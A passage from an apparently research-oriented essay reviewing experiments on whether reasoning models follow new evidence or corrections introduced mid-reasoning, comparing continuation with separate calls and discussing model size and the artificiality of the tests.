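However, space alone may not be enough. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models reason about an image, replaced it with a similar image that had a different answer, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the models' own reasoning, and let them continue. The reasoning version of the largest Qwen model they tested answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it started with the new image, but only 34.1% when it continued from the old reasoning.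 Accuracy recovered to 85.4% when the request to look again came in a new user message.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models during mathematics and programming problems to correct a detail of the task. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late, partly because the models doubted it and continued with the original problem. Adding a short note in the model's own voice that the correction was genuine fixed this on the easier mathematics questions. Putting the correction in a new user message worked slightly less well than the note.

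A note in the model's own voice worked in one experiment and failed in the other, perhaps because the new information was in a different position. Wu and colleagues inserted the correction after the old reasoning, whereas Shi and colleagues replaced the old image, which came before the reasoning. This explanation would fit the effect of input order that Li and colleagues found, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

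Another option is to withhold all of the old reasoning from the final call, as Diehl and Lim do in their system, although that call can't recover a fact that the search never found. In tests by Li and colleagues, dropping the old reasoning when the final call wasn't allowed to reason lowered scores by 4 to 19 points with gold evidence and by 11 to 46 points with distractors.

### Larger models and real updates

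Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested are small and open, and they compared the two arrangements directly on only three of them. With continuation, larger Qwen3 models followed the evidence somewhat more often than smaller ones. On the HotpotQA questions that all four Qwen3 models could be tested on, the rate rose from 8.7% at 4 billion parameters to 21.4% at 32 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested only with a separate call, followed the evidence in 58.4% of conflicts, less often than gpt-oss-20b or Gemma, although each model had a different set of questions.

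Outside researchers can't run the continuation test on most closed models, because the companies' interfaces don't let them insert text into the model's response. They can run tests that spread new information over several turns, but the results vary widely. In *DERELAB (2026)*, which uses rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of the conversations where the correct answer had changed, while the smaller GPT-5-mini did so in 2%.

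The conflicts are also artificial. Li and colleagues changed one fact and kept only questions for which each trace clearly stated its own answer, so a more tentative trace might be easier to override. In continuation, the model gets no signal that the evidence has changed. A real update might come with a date or an explanation. It would also often arrive after the reasoning, where these results suggest it has more influence.

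The answers were typically four or five tokens long, so the results may not carry over to reports in which some claims are outdated and others aren't. The traces were short too, averaging 68 tokens for Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. Longer traces could be harder to override. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy on the new image fell steadily as they kept more of the old reasoning.
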